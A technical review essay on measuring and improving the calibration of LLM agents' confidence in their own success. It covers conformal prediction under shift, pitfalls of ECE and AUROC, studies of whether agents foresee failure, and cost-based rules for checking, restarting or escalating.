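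Even when it uses the true success rate, the correction can leave large errors. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that reads a coding agent's trajectory as it grows and forecasts the outcome once the program is at least 95% confident. The program learned from nine agents and forecast outcomes for a tenth. Correcting for the tenth agent's actual success rate cut the failure forecasts' average overconfidence from 0.106 to 0.042.

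Most of this improvement came from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, whose runs were all recorded as successes. The program had wrongly forecast failure for 25 of them. Cao's figures imply that without those 25 runs, the average was already 0.042 before the correction. For GPT-5 mini, the program forecast an average 97% chance of success, but only 78% of runs succeeded. The correction narrowed this gap only from 19 points to 14, so a trajectory that indicated success in other agents was weaker evidence of success in this one.

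### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For an agent's run, the set can contain success, failure, both or neither. The standard method has three steps:

1. For each of n labelled runs, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.
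2. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable miss rate.
3. For a new run, include every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. A forecast of 80% success then gives a set containing only success, while a forecast of 60% gives a set containing both success and failure.

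The guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold. Lin and colleagues point out that steps within a run aren't exchangeable, since each depends on those before it. Calibrating this method on single steps therefore gives no guarantee for the whole run.

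Small changes to the system can break exchangeability even if the tasks stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed models' numerical precision or sampling randomness after calibration. Tests that kept these settings fixed could substantially overstate how often the prediction sets contained the right answer after the change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes another case, in which a model calibrated while answering alone later sees other agents' answers and tends to conform to them.

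A severe shift may be detectable from the sets themselves, because many of them come out empty. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models on one collection of network traffic and tested them on another. Two of the models still ranked the right label first 77–78% of the time, but their sets never contained it. Confident forecasts on the first collection had produced a strict threshold, which almost no label met on the second. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, when at most 10% should be under exchangeability. This check needs no labels, but it would miss an agent that remains just as confident after reading half a table.

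The weighted version of the method gives each old run the importance weight w(x) and assigns the new run's weight to a placeholder score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. If the new run's weight exceeds 10% of the total, no finite score reaches that level, and the set includes every outcome. With exact weights, a completely new situation therefore produces a valid set that rules nothing out. If someone estimates the weights and caps them, as Afrin and Shihab did, the same situation can produce an ordinary-looking set with no guarantee.

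The adaptive version changes the target miss rate after each run:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The average miss rate approaches 10% in the long run under any shift, but after 1,000 runs the bound only guarantees that it is within about 9 percentage points of 10%.

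| Version | Assumption about the change | Data needed from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Old and new runs remain exchangeable | None |
| Weighted | p(y\|x) stays the same, and old runs include every kind of new run | Trajectories, without outcomes |
| Adaptive | None | The true outcome of each run, soon after its forecast |

An adaptive method can meet its average target and still fail on a rare fault. If 5% of runs contain a truncated read, the method could miss all of them and 5.3% of the other runs, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Adaptive methods also depend on correct feedback. If nobody discovers that a total came from half a table, the run is counted as a success and the method doesn't correct for the error.

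### What a few new labels can do

No method can guarantee calibration in new conditions without either labels or an assumption about what has changed. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two sets of new conditions that look identical but have success rates of 25% and 75%. Without labels, any method must give the same forecast in both, so the forecast is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

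They also measured how much 16 labelled answers from the new tasks help. The table shows the average change in Brier score compared with the judges' unadjusted forecasts, and the share of 448 transfers in which the correction made the score worse.

| Correction | Labels | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old tasks | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new tasks | −0.171 | 9% |
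| Platt scaling | Old tasks | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new tasks | −0.136 | 12% |

New labels made a large difference to Platt scaling but only a small one to temperature scaling. Temperatures fitted on old tasks probably transferred fairly well because these small judges were overconfident almost everywhere, so making their forecasts less confident helped on most tasks. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on old tasks raised the Brier score by 0.052, while fitting it on 16 new answers lowered the score by the same amount.

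Labeling randomly chosen runs is less useful for rare situations. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, there is an 85% chance that none of 16 randomly chosen runs will include it. A developer who wants to know how an agent behaves when the fault occurs has to cause it deliberately.

### Creating the shift on purpose

The simplest design holds out a whole environment, tool or type of fault from both training and calibration. Holding out random runs isn't enough, because similar runs remain in the calibration data. Cao's test held out one agent at a time, and a second version held out two so that one unchanged program could make forecasts for both. Such a test can also fail to measure calibration. When Cao repeated the procedure on a second benchmark, the program's confidence was never high enough to forecast success for GPT-5 mini, so its calibration there remains unknown.

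The result also depends on which labels the researchers use. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance that a robot will complete a task, and its tests change the objects, camera and lighting, among other things. Before testing under each change, the researchers recalibrate with some labels from the new conditions. The tests therefore show that the estimates remain useful to someone who can collect new labels, but they don't show whether the original estimates would have stayed calibrated without recalibration.

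A graded design keeps the task the same and increases the disturbance in stages. Lehmann and colleagues used artificial clouds that covered about 20% of the image at the first level and all of it at the fifth. In a test of an agent, a tool could return 95%, 75% or 50% of a table, and a well-calibrated agent's confidence would fall along with its success rate. The results should also include the undisturbed condition. One alternative classifier roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108.

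Graded tests can also change which model looks best. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 models by ECE on clean images and again at the third cloud level. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal for language models. One variant of its method had a low ECE on familiar data, but did worse than the models' raw token probabilities when the researchers calibrated it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another.

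Reporting results separately for each disturbance can reveal failures that an average hides. In the robot tests, one model had a high success rate but a poor log loss when the lighting changed, which suggests that it failed a few times when it was very confident of success. A failed run with a 99% forecast of success adds 4.6 to the total log loss, about as much as 460 successful runs with the same forecast.

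### Too few rare cases for ECE

A rare fault barely changes an agent's overall ECE. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 runs. It succeeds on 90% of the 980 ordinary runs but fails all 20 runs with a truncated read. Its ECE is only 0.018, even though the agent is overconfident by 90 percentage points on the runs with the fault.

Computing the ECE on the 20 faulty runs alone creates the opposite problem. Suppose another agent is perfectly calibrated on such runs and states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on five runs each. With five runs in a group, the success rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so it often differs from the stated confidence by chance. The measured ECE would average 0.15, although the true value is 0. With 500 runs in each group, the average would be about 0.015.

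Putting all 20 runs into one group lowers this average to about 0.07, but then overconfidence at 90% can cancel underconfidence at 60%. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that using more groups gives a more detailed picture if there are enough data, but a poor one otherwise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of groups that minimizes their bound on the bias. With 20 runs, no grouping gives a precise estimate.

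For a rare fault, it is better to report the number of runs, the mean confidence and the success rate with its uncertainty. If 12 of 20 runs succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 36% to 81%. An agent that stated 80% confidence on every run looks 20 points overconfident, but 80% is inside the interval, so the agent could still be well calibrated.

### Forecasts made during a run

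An agent can state its confidence at every step, but all the steps in a run share the same final outcome. Measured calibration therefore depends on whether each run or each step is weighted equally. Hathidara tested an untrained agent with seven billion parameters in ALFWorld, a simulated household. It succeeded in 20.1% of runs, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, which implies that failed runs were about four times as long as successful ones. An agent that stated 20% confidence at every step would be calibrated over runs but overconfident by about 14 percentage points over steps.

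Lin and colleagues therefore require calibration to hold separately at each checkpoint, among the runs that reach it. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed, and 40 of the successes finish before step 50, while every failure continues past it. The success rate is 50% at the start but 17% (10 of 60) among runs that reach step 50. An agent that gives a 37.5% chance of success at both points has an ECE of 0 over all 160 forecasts, but it is 12.5 points underconfident at the start and 21 points overconfident at step 50. In real runs of up to 50 steps with four models, Lin and colleagues found that pooling the checkpoints hid late overconfidence in this way.

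Discrimination has a similar problem. An agent's confidence may be higher in successful runs because the task is easy, because successful runs end sooner, or because the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these possibilities with four versions of AUROC that differ mainly in the steps they compare.

| Measure | Comparison | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Easier tasks, step number, foresight about the attempt |
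| Between-task | The same, after replacing each confidence with the average for its task | Easier tasks |
| Within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks that have both | Step number, foresight about the attempt |
| Depth-matched within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step, averaged over all such points | Foresight about the attempt |

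For example, suppose an agent makes one forecast per attempt, always giving a 90% chance of success on an easy task and 30% on a hard one. It succeeds in nine of ten attempts at the easy task and one of ten at the hard one. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but its AUROC within each task is 0.5 because it gives the same forecast for successful and failed attempts.

Suppose an agent's confidence falls by one point at every step, whatever happens. It attempts the same task twice, succeeding after 10 steps and failing after 50. The within-task AUROC is 0.90, because the failed attempt has many late steps with low confidence. The depth-matched AUROC is 0.5, because the two attempts have the same confidence at any given step. Step number can also affect the between-task measure, since tasks with many long failures have more late steps in their averages. Comparing only the first few steps largely avoids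 this.

The next table gives Hathidara's results for the untrained agent on 128 household tasks. The last column replaces the agent's confidence with a rule that ranks earlier steps above later ones.

| Measure | Agent, all steps | Agent, first three steps | Step number alone, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Between-task | 0.88 | 0.83 | – |
| Within-task | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
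| Depth-matched within-task | 0.63 | – | 0.50 |

The agent's pooled AUROC of 0.74 is lower than the 0.82 from counting steps. But over the first three steps, step number has a pooled AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, so it can't guide early decisions. The agent does better over those steps, mostly because it distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. This can help a user choose which tasks to delegate, but not which of two attempts at the same task to trust. There is less evidence that the agent can predict which attempts will succeed, because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both a success and a failure.

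In recorded runs from three environments, a regression on step number and output length alone predicted outcomes with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In two of the three, it beat the confidence of agents trained to predict their own outcomes. Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used the step number. A pooled AUROC over all steps is therefore not enough to show that an agent foresees failure.

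Fifty forecasts from one run share a single outcome, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts from fifty separate runs. Computing confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks accounts for this, while resampling single steps makes the intervals too narrow.

### What a calibration report should state

A sound report lets readers judge whether its figures apply to their own tasks. The examples in this table are invented and involve an agent that prepares quarterly reports.

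| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Reports for 40 companies, none of them in the training or calibration data |
| System | Model version, prompt, tools, numerical precision, sampling settings and step limit |
| Forecast | The chance that every total is correct, stated before the first action and at steps 40 and 80 |
| Outcome | A person checks the totals against the original records |
| Missing forecasts | 12 runs without a usable number, with results both including and excluding them |
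| Ordinary conditions | 400 runs: mean confidence 84%, success rate 80%, Brier score 0.14 |
| Each fault separately | Truncated reads, 40 runs: mean confidence 83%, success rate 30% (95% interval 17% to 47%) |
| Discrimination | Depth-matched within-task AUROC, and pooled AUROC beside that of step number alone |
| Recalibration | Method, number of labels, and whether they came from the old or the new conditions |

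Missing forecasts can be numerous enough to change the result. One of Afrin and Shihab's judges gave no usable number for up to 21% of answers. Afrin and Shihab entered 0.5 for each of these answers, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Cao's program made no forecast for 2,167 of 4,989 runs, so its calibration figures describe only the runs on which it became confident.

Whoever checks the outcome needs the original records, because a total calculated from half a table would match the tool's own output. The report should also give separate results for ordinary and faulty runs, because the tester chose how many runs would contain a fault. In this example, the agent is 4 points overconfident in ordinary runs and 53 points after a truncated read. Its average overconfidence would be about 4.5 points if truncated reads occurred in 1% of real runs and 14 points if they occurred in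 20%.

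## Can an agent tell that it will fail?

An agent can foresee failure only if it reports less confidence in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. Rescaling its confidence scores can't create this difference. Several research groups have looked for the difference by asking agents how likely they are to succeed, without first training them to forecast their own results.

### Before, during and after a coding task

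Kaddour and colleagues had three models each attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines in four files on average. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, this reviewer could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it read the trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it read the finished patch. In a variant of this last review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

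The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Ordinary review of the patch | Review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

For all three models, estimates made before work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had also seen the patch. None of these differences is statistically significant. For example, Claude's early AUROC of 0.64 has a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.78.

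Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

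Watching the work in progress made the reviewers more doubtful but generally no better at telling successes from failures. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, by almost the same amount in successes and failures. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the third, below its actual success rate, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

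Asking the reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. Because all the estimates were too high, this would have improved calibration even if the reviewers had found nothing. To check whether they had, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop on working patches with the drop on broken ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so rescaling them would have worked as well. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that Claude and Gemini found some real faults, but the samples are too small to be sure.

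In one case, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line fix for a library catalogue would work. The reviewer looking for bugs estimated 25%, because it noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field. The fix failed. The more thorough review cost an average of $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

A single attempt at a task doesn't show how likely an agent was to succeed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models' estimates of their own success rates, based on the task description alone, with their results over 32 attempts at each task. On two sets of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and two models with nine billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success,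 but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Path switching in long searches

Li and colleagues tracked confidence over much longer runs. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, on three research benchmarks. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, making up to 80 calls to a search engine and a page reader, and stated its confidence at every step.

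The average AUROC of this confidence was only 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the end. These agents could therefore tell many of their failures from their successes at the end, but they were still far too confident, averaging 65% when 31% of runs succeeded. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did worse than stated confidence, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than it at any point.

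Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. The earlier search for a headmaster is an example.

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Reword the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to a search that combines both clues | 55% |
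| 5 | Open a page about Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent's confidence was lowest in the run on the search that led to the right person. Stopping the agent at step four because its confidence was falling would have prevented it from succeeding.

Switching occurred in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures are probably too low, because Li and colleagues detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In a sample of 200 runs, this method found about three quarters of the switches that human readers marked.

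The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in the steps before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions could have produced this pattern by causing both more switches and worse forecasts, so Li and colleagues grouped one model's BrowseComp questions by difficulty. The AUROC still rose in every group between the step before the last switch and five steps after it, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

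This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has seen more evidence. An agent also can't know at the time that a switch will be its last.

The wording of the question may also affect the forecasts. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model and again found weak early forecasts and strong late ones. But both prompts asked about the chance of success if the agent continued on its current path. An agent about to change direction could correctly answer 20% and still be likely to succeed by another route.

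Some evidence of failure was available before a run ended. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read the first half of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence at that point. By the end of the runs, GLM-4.7's own confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's ratings.

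### Restarting afterwards or intervening midway

Li and colleagues then compared two ways to act on low confidence. The first made the agent pause, reflect and plan again whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The second let the agent finish, then started a new run if its final confidence was below 90%, up to ten runs in total. It also told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

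False alarms help explain the difference. The next table shows the results of treating low confidence as a prediction of failure. On average, 62% of all runs failed.

| Rule | Flagged runs that failed | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% halfway | 68% | 62% |
| Below 90% halfway | 64% | 96% |
| Below 80% at the end | 95% | 46% |
| Below 90% at the end | 88% | 76% |

Runs flagged halfway through were hardly more likely to fail than any others, and about a third of interventions at that point would have interrupted a run that was going to succeed. But few of the runs flagged at the end were correct. Intervening midway may also add little because the agents already change direction on their own.

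The comparison doesn't prove that timing alone made the difference, because a restarted agent also had a clean context and knew which answer to avoid. Restarting suits web research better than work that can't be undone, since searching again does no harm.

The result also doesn't justify shortening runs to make room for more attempts. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five engineering tasks, with either one full-length run or two half-length runs. From each pair of short runs, the researchers kept the result that did better on the test cases the agent could see. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, and it was still 3.4 points ahead when the better short run was chosen in hindsight.

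### Whether models act on their estimates

A model could make poor decisions because its forecasts are wrong or because it ignores them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separated these possibilities by offering models programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each of nine contracts in a row, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had succeeded.

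Half of the tasks could be solved by all the models, and half by none. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. For a given amount of profit so far, a single confidence threshold predicted nearly all of a model's decisions. The models were somewhat risk-averse, and they lost money mainly because they overestimated their chances of success. For example, if a model estimates an 80% chance of success on a contract, accepting is sensible because the expected profit is 60 cents. But if the real chance is 40%, the model loses 20 cents on average.

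Some models learned from their failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident, declined more contracts and earned much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate had fallen to about half by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so greater general ability didn't guarantee better learning.

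Most of the improvement came from caution rather than better discrimination, since AUROC rose only slightly. Suppose a model earns $1 for each contract it solves and loses $1 for each one it accepts but fails. It can solve 70% of the contracts in the half it is more confident about, and 30% of the rest. It breaks even if it accepts every contract, but earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered if it accepts only the first half, even though it ranks the contracts the same way in both cases.

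Barkan and colleagues told the models to treat each failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. Even with this considerable help, all of them remained overconfident. However, the researchers switched off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before forecasting the result, and reasoning might have improved the estimates.

### Changes across model generations

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling questions, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline.

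Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. Calibration and discrimination were both slightly worse on GAIA's harder questions.

A model can become better calibrated without getting better at telling which of its attempts will fail. If it always states 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while its AUROC stays at 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that calibration has improved because developers deliberately trained for it. Both explanations could be true, and neither change would necessarily help an agent identify its failures.

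Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look overconfident. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When an agent solves such a task correctly and says so, it can be scored as confident but wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, and calibration looked considerably better on them. With so few tasks, though, a strong model's AUROC depends on a handful of failures.

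These results matter most when nobody reviews the agent's work. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same Princeton group, contrasts coding assistants, whose output a person usually checks, with customer-service agents that act alone. A 90% success rate may be good enough for a coding assistant, but it is unacceptable for a customer-service agent if the failures are unpredictable.

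Cole and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model made eight attempts at each task. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100 on hidden test cases and asked each model to forecast its score from the log of its run. All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it in only 55% of runs.

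Even so, the forecasts partly distinguished better attempts from worse ones at the same task, as well as easy tasks from hard ones. Always choosing the best attempt would have improved on choosing at random. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of that improvement, and choosing by the score on the visible test cases achieved 50%.

The models were much worse at predicting how new conditions would affect their scores. Scores were 18 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. On two tasks that required solutions to work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions, the models predicted scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33.

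In half of all runs, the agent noted that its work might not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest. Cole and colleagues also gave some agents an extra hour and told them to check every change against the visible cases. These agents kept their original work more often but scored no better, since the visible cases couldn't show what the hidden ones would test.

### Why studies disagree about early and late estimates

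Kaddour and colleagues found early estimates slightly better than late ones, while Li and colleagues found late ones far better. In both studies, early estimates only weakly distinguished runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. The results differ at the end of a run, where the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' study and averaged 0.85 in Li and colleagues' study.

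| Study and task | What the forecaster could see | Early AUROC | Final AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, software repair | The code, then the patch, without running either | 0.53–0.64 before the work | 0.51–0.58 |
| Li and colleagues, research questions | The results of its own searches | At most 0.60 halfway | 0.85 |
| Li and colleagues, command-line tasks | The output of its own commands | 0.66–0.78 halfway | 0.79–0.87 |

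The type of task explains part of the difference. By the end of a search, the agent can compare its proposed answer with every clue in the question, whereas a software patch may look right and still fail a hidden test. But the final AUROC was also high on command-line tasks, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

The information available to the forecaster probably matters more. The command-line agents had run their own programs and read the error messages, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read. Those reviewers had also studied the code before making their early estimate, whereas the search agents started with only a question. The command-line agents switched paths less often than the BrowseComp agents, an average of 2.1 times compared with 8.5, which may be why their confidence was more informative halfway through.

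However, seeing the results of its own actions doesn't always help an agent predict whether it will succeed. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair software in up to 70 tool calls and estimate their chance of success after each call. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successful runs from failing ones at the end than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models first improved and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, so the gap between the two widened and then closed.

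The studies also measure different abilities. A forecast made before the agent starts can only separate easy tasks from hard ones, because all attempts at a task look the same at that point. A later forecast can also separate good attempts from bad ones, and a pooled AUROC mixes the two abilities. Kaddour and colleagues had only one attempt per model at each task, so their data can't show which ability changed.

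Accuracy and discrimination can also move in different directions. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 tasks in simulated homes. In about half of the runs, the simulator introduced faults without an error message, such as making the agent drop an object. Before each run, the model listed the parts of the task it expected to complete, and afterwards it listed the parts it thought it had completed. Each time, it also gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. All eight models made more accurate lists after the run than before it, but AUROC rose for only five.

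Later evidence can mislead an agent that misreads what happened. In one run, an agent dropped its bread, noticed that its hand was empty and concluded with 88% confidence that it had made progress by eating the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor. Yang and colleagues found that agents became more confident of final success after both real and false signs of progress.

An early estimate is therefore mainly useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent. A late estimate is better for deciding whether to accept a result, if the agent has seen evidence about whether the result is correct.

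### From confidence to a decision

A probability becomes useful when it changes what someone does. A simple rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the chance that the current work is correct, after any correction for overconfidence, and let L be the cost of delivering a wrong result. The other quantities are:

- k, the cost of a check, and d, the share of errors it finds
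- r, the cost of a new run, and s, the chance that the new run succeeds
- A, the cost of asking a person to do the job.

Continuing without a check has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Restarting costs R = r + (1 − s)L. A check is followed by a restart if it finds an error, so its expected cost is

k + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L].

Suppose an agent has prepared a quarterly report, and a wrong report would cost the company $200. A check costs $5, finds 80% of errors and raises no false alarms. A new run costs $10 and has an 80% chance of success, so its expected cost is R = $10 + 0.2 × $200 = $50. A person would do the job correctly for $60.

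| Chance that the report is correct | Continue | Check | Restart | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | **$6** | $7.40 | $50 | $60 |
| 70% | $60 | **$29** | $50 | $60 |
| 30% | $140 | $61 | **$50** | $60 |

With these costs, the agent should deliver the report if p is above about 96%, restart if p is below about 44%, and run the check if p is between those values.

Whether the agent should restart or ask a person depends on why its confidence is low. A new attempt may well succeed if something went wrong in this one, but it will probably fail too if the task itself is too hard. With s at 40% instead of 80%, a restart costs $130, and asking a person becomes the best choice when p is 30%. An agent that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones can't tell whether something went wrong in this particular attempt.

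The value of a check depends on whether it uses new evidence. If a tool returned only half of a table, adding up the same rows again would find almost no errors. If such a check finds 10% of errors and p is 70%, checking costs $60.50, slightly more than delivering the report unchecked. Comparing the row count with the original database would be far more useful.

In the same example, suppose 70% of reports are correct but the agent gives each one a 97% chance of being correct. It delivers every report, at an average cost of $60 per report. If it correctly stated 70% for each, it would check them all, at an average cost of $29. If it knew exactly which reports were wrong, it would restart only those, at an average cost of $15. Here better calibration saves $31 per report, and perfect discrimination would save another $14.

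The rule also works during a run if the resources needed for the remaining steps are counted against continuing. But the agent can restart only while its actions can be undone, so the best time to check is just before an irreversible step.

### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would have current frontier models attempt the same tasks many times, under controlled shifts, and give forecasts throughout each run. Existing studies cover parts of this. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran nine frontier models four times on each of 69 software tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of attempts but solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once, so it solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. Cole and colleagues come closest to the full experiment. They used eight attempts per task and hidden conditions, but asked for forecasts only after each run.

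The tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard. If a model has a 95% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed on all eight attempts for about two thirds of tasks, leaving no failures to compare with the successes. At 50%, fewer than 1% of tasks will have eight identical outcomes.

Each task should come in an ordinary version and several versions with one fault each, such as a refused file, a silently shortened table or a tool whose rule has changed. At fixed steps, researchers should ask a copy of the agent how likely this attempt is to succeed by any route. Using a copy prevents the question from affecting the run. The main measure would be the depth-matched AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task at the same step. Researchers should also check whether each fault lowers the agent's confidence as much as it lowers the success rate.

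A separate model, the monitor, should read the same partial trajectories and forecast which attempts will fail. If neither the agent nor the monitor can identify them, the trajectories probably don't contain enough evidence, and the agent needs a check that provides more. If only the monitor can, the trajectories contain the evidence but the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect it. If the agent ranks its ordinary attempts well by how likely they are to succeed but stays just as confident after a silent fault, rescaling would correct its confidence in ordinary runs, but it would still be overconfident after the fault.

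## Does trained confidence hold on unfamiliar tasks?

Researchers have tried two ways to improve forecasts of an agent's success. Some leave the agent unchanged and fit a calibrator, a separate model that reads a run and outputs a probability of success. Others train the agent to state more accurate confidence. Both can work well on tasks like those used for training, but users will also give the agent unfamiliar tasks.

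A few labelled runs from the new tasks can often correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but they can't fix it if it no longer separates successes from failures. A fair test therefore includes both ECE and AUROC on the new tasks, ideally alongside the results of a calibrator fitted directly on those tasks.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues fit a calibrator with their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). HTC collects the logarithms of these probabilities from every step of a run and condenses them into 48 numerical features of four kinds.

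| Kind of feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change between steps | Whether the token probabilities rise, fall or jump during the run |
| Stability within steps | How much they vary from token to token |
| Position | Their values in the first and last steps |
| Structure | The number of steps and their length |

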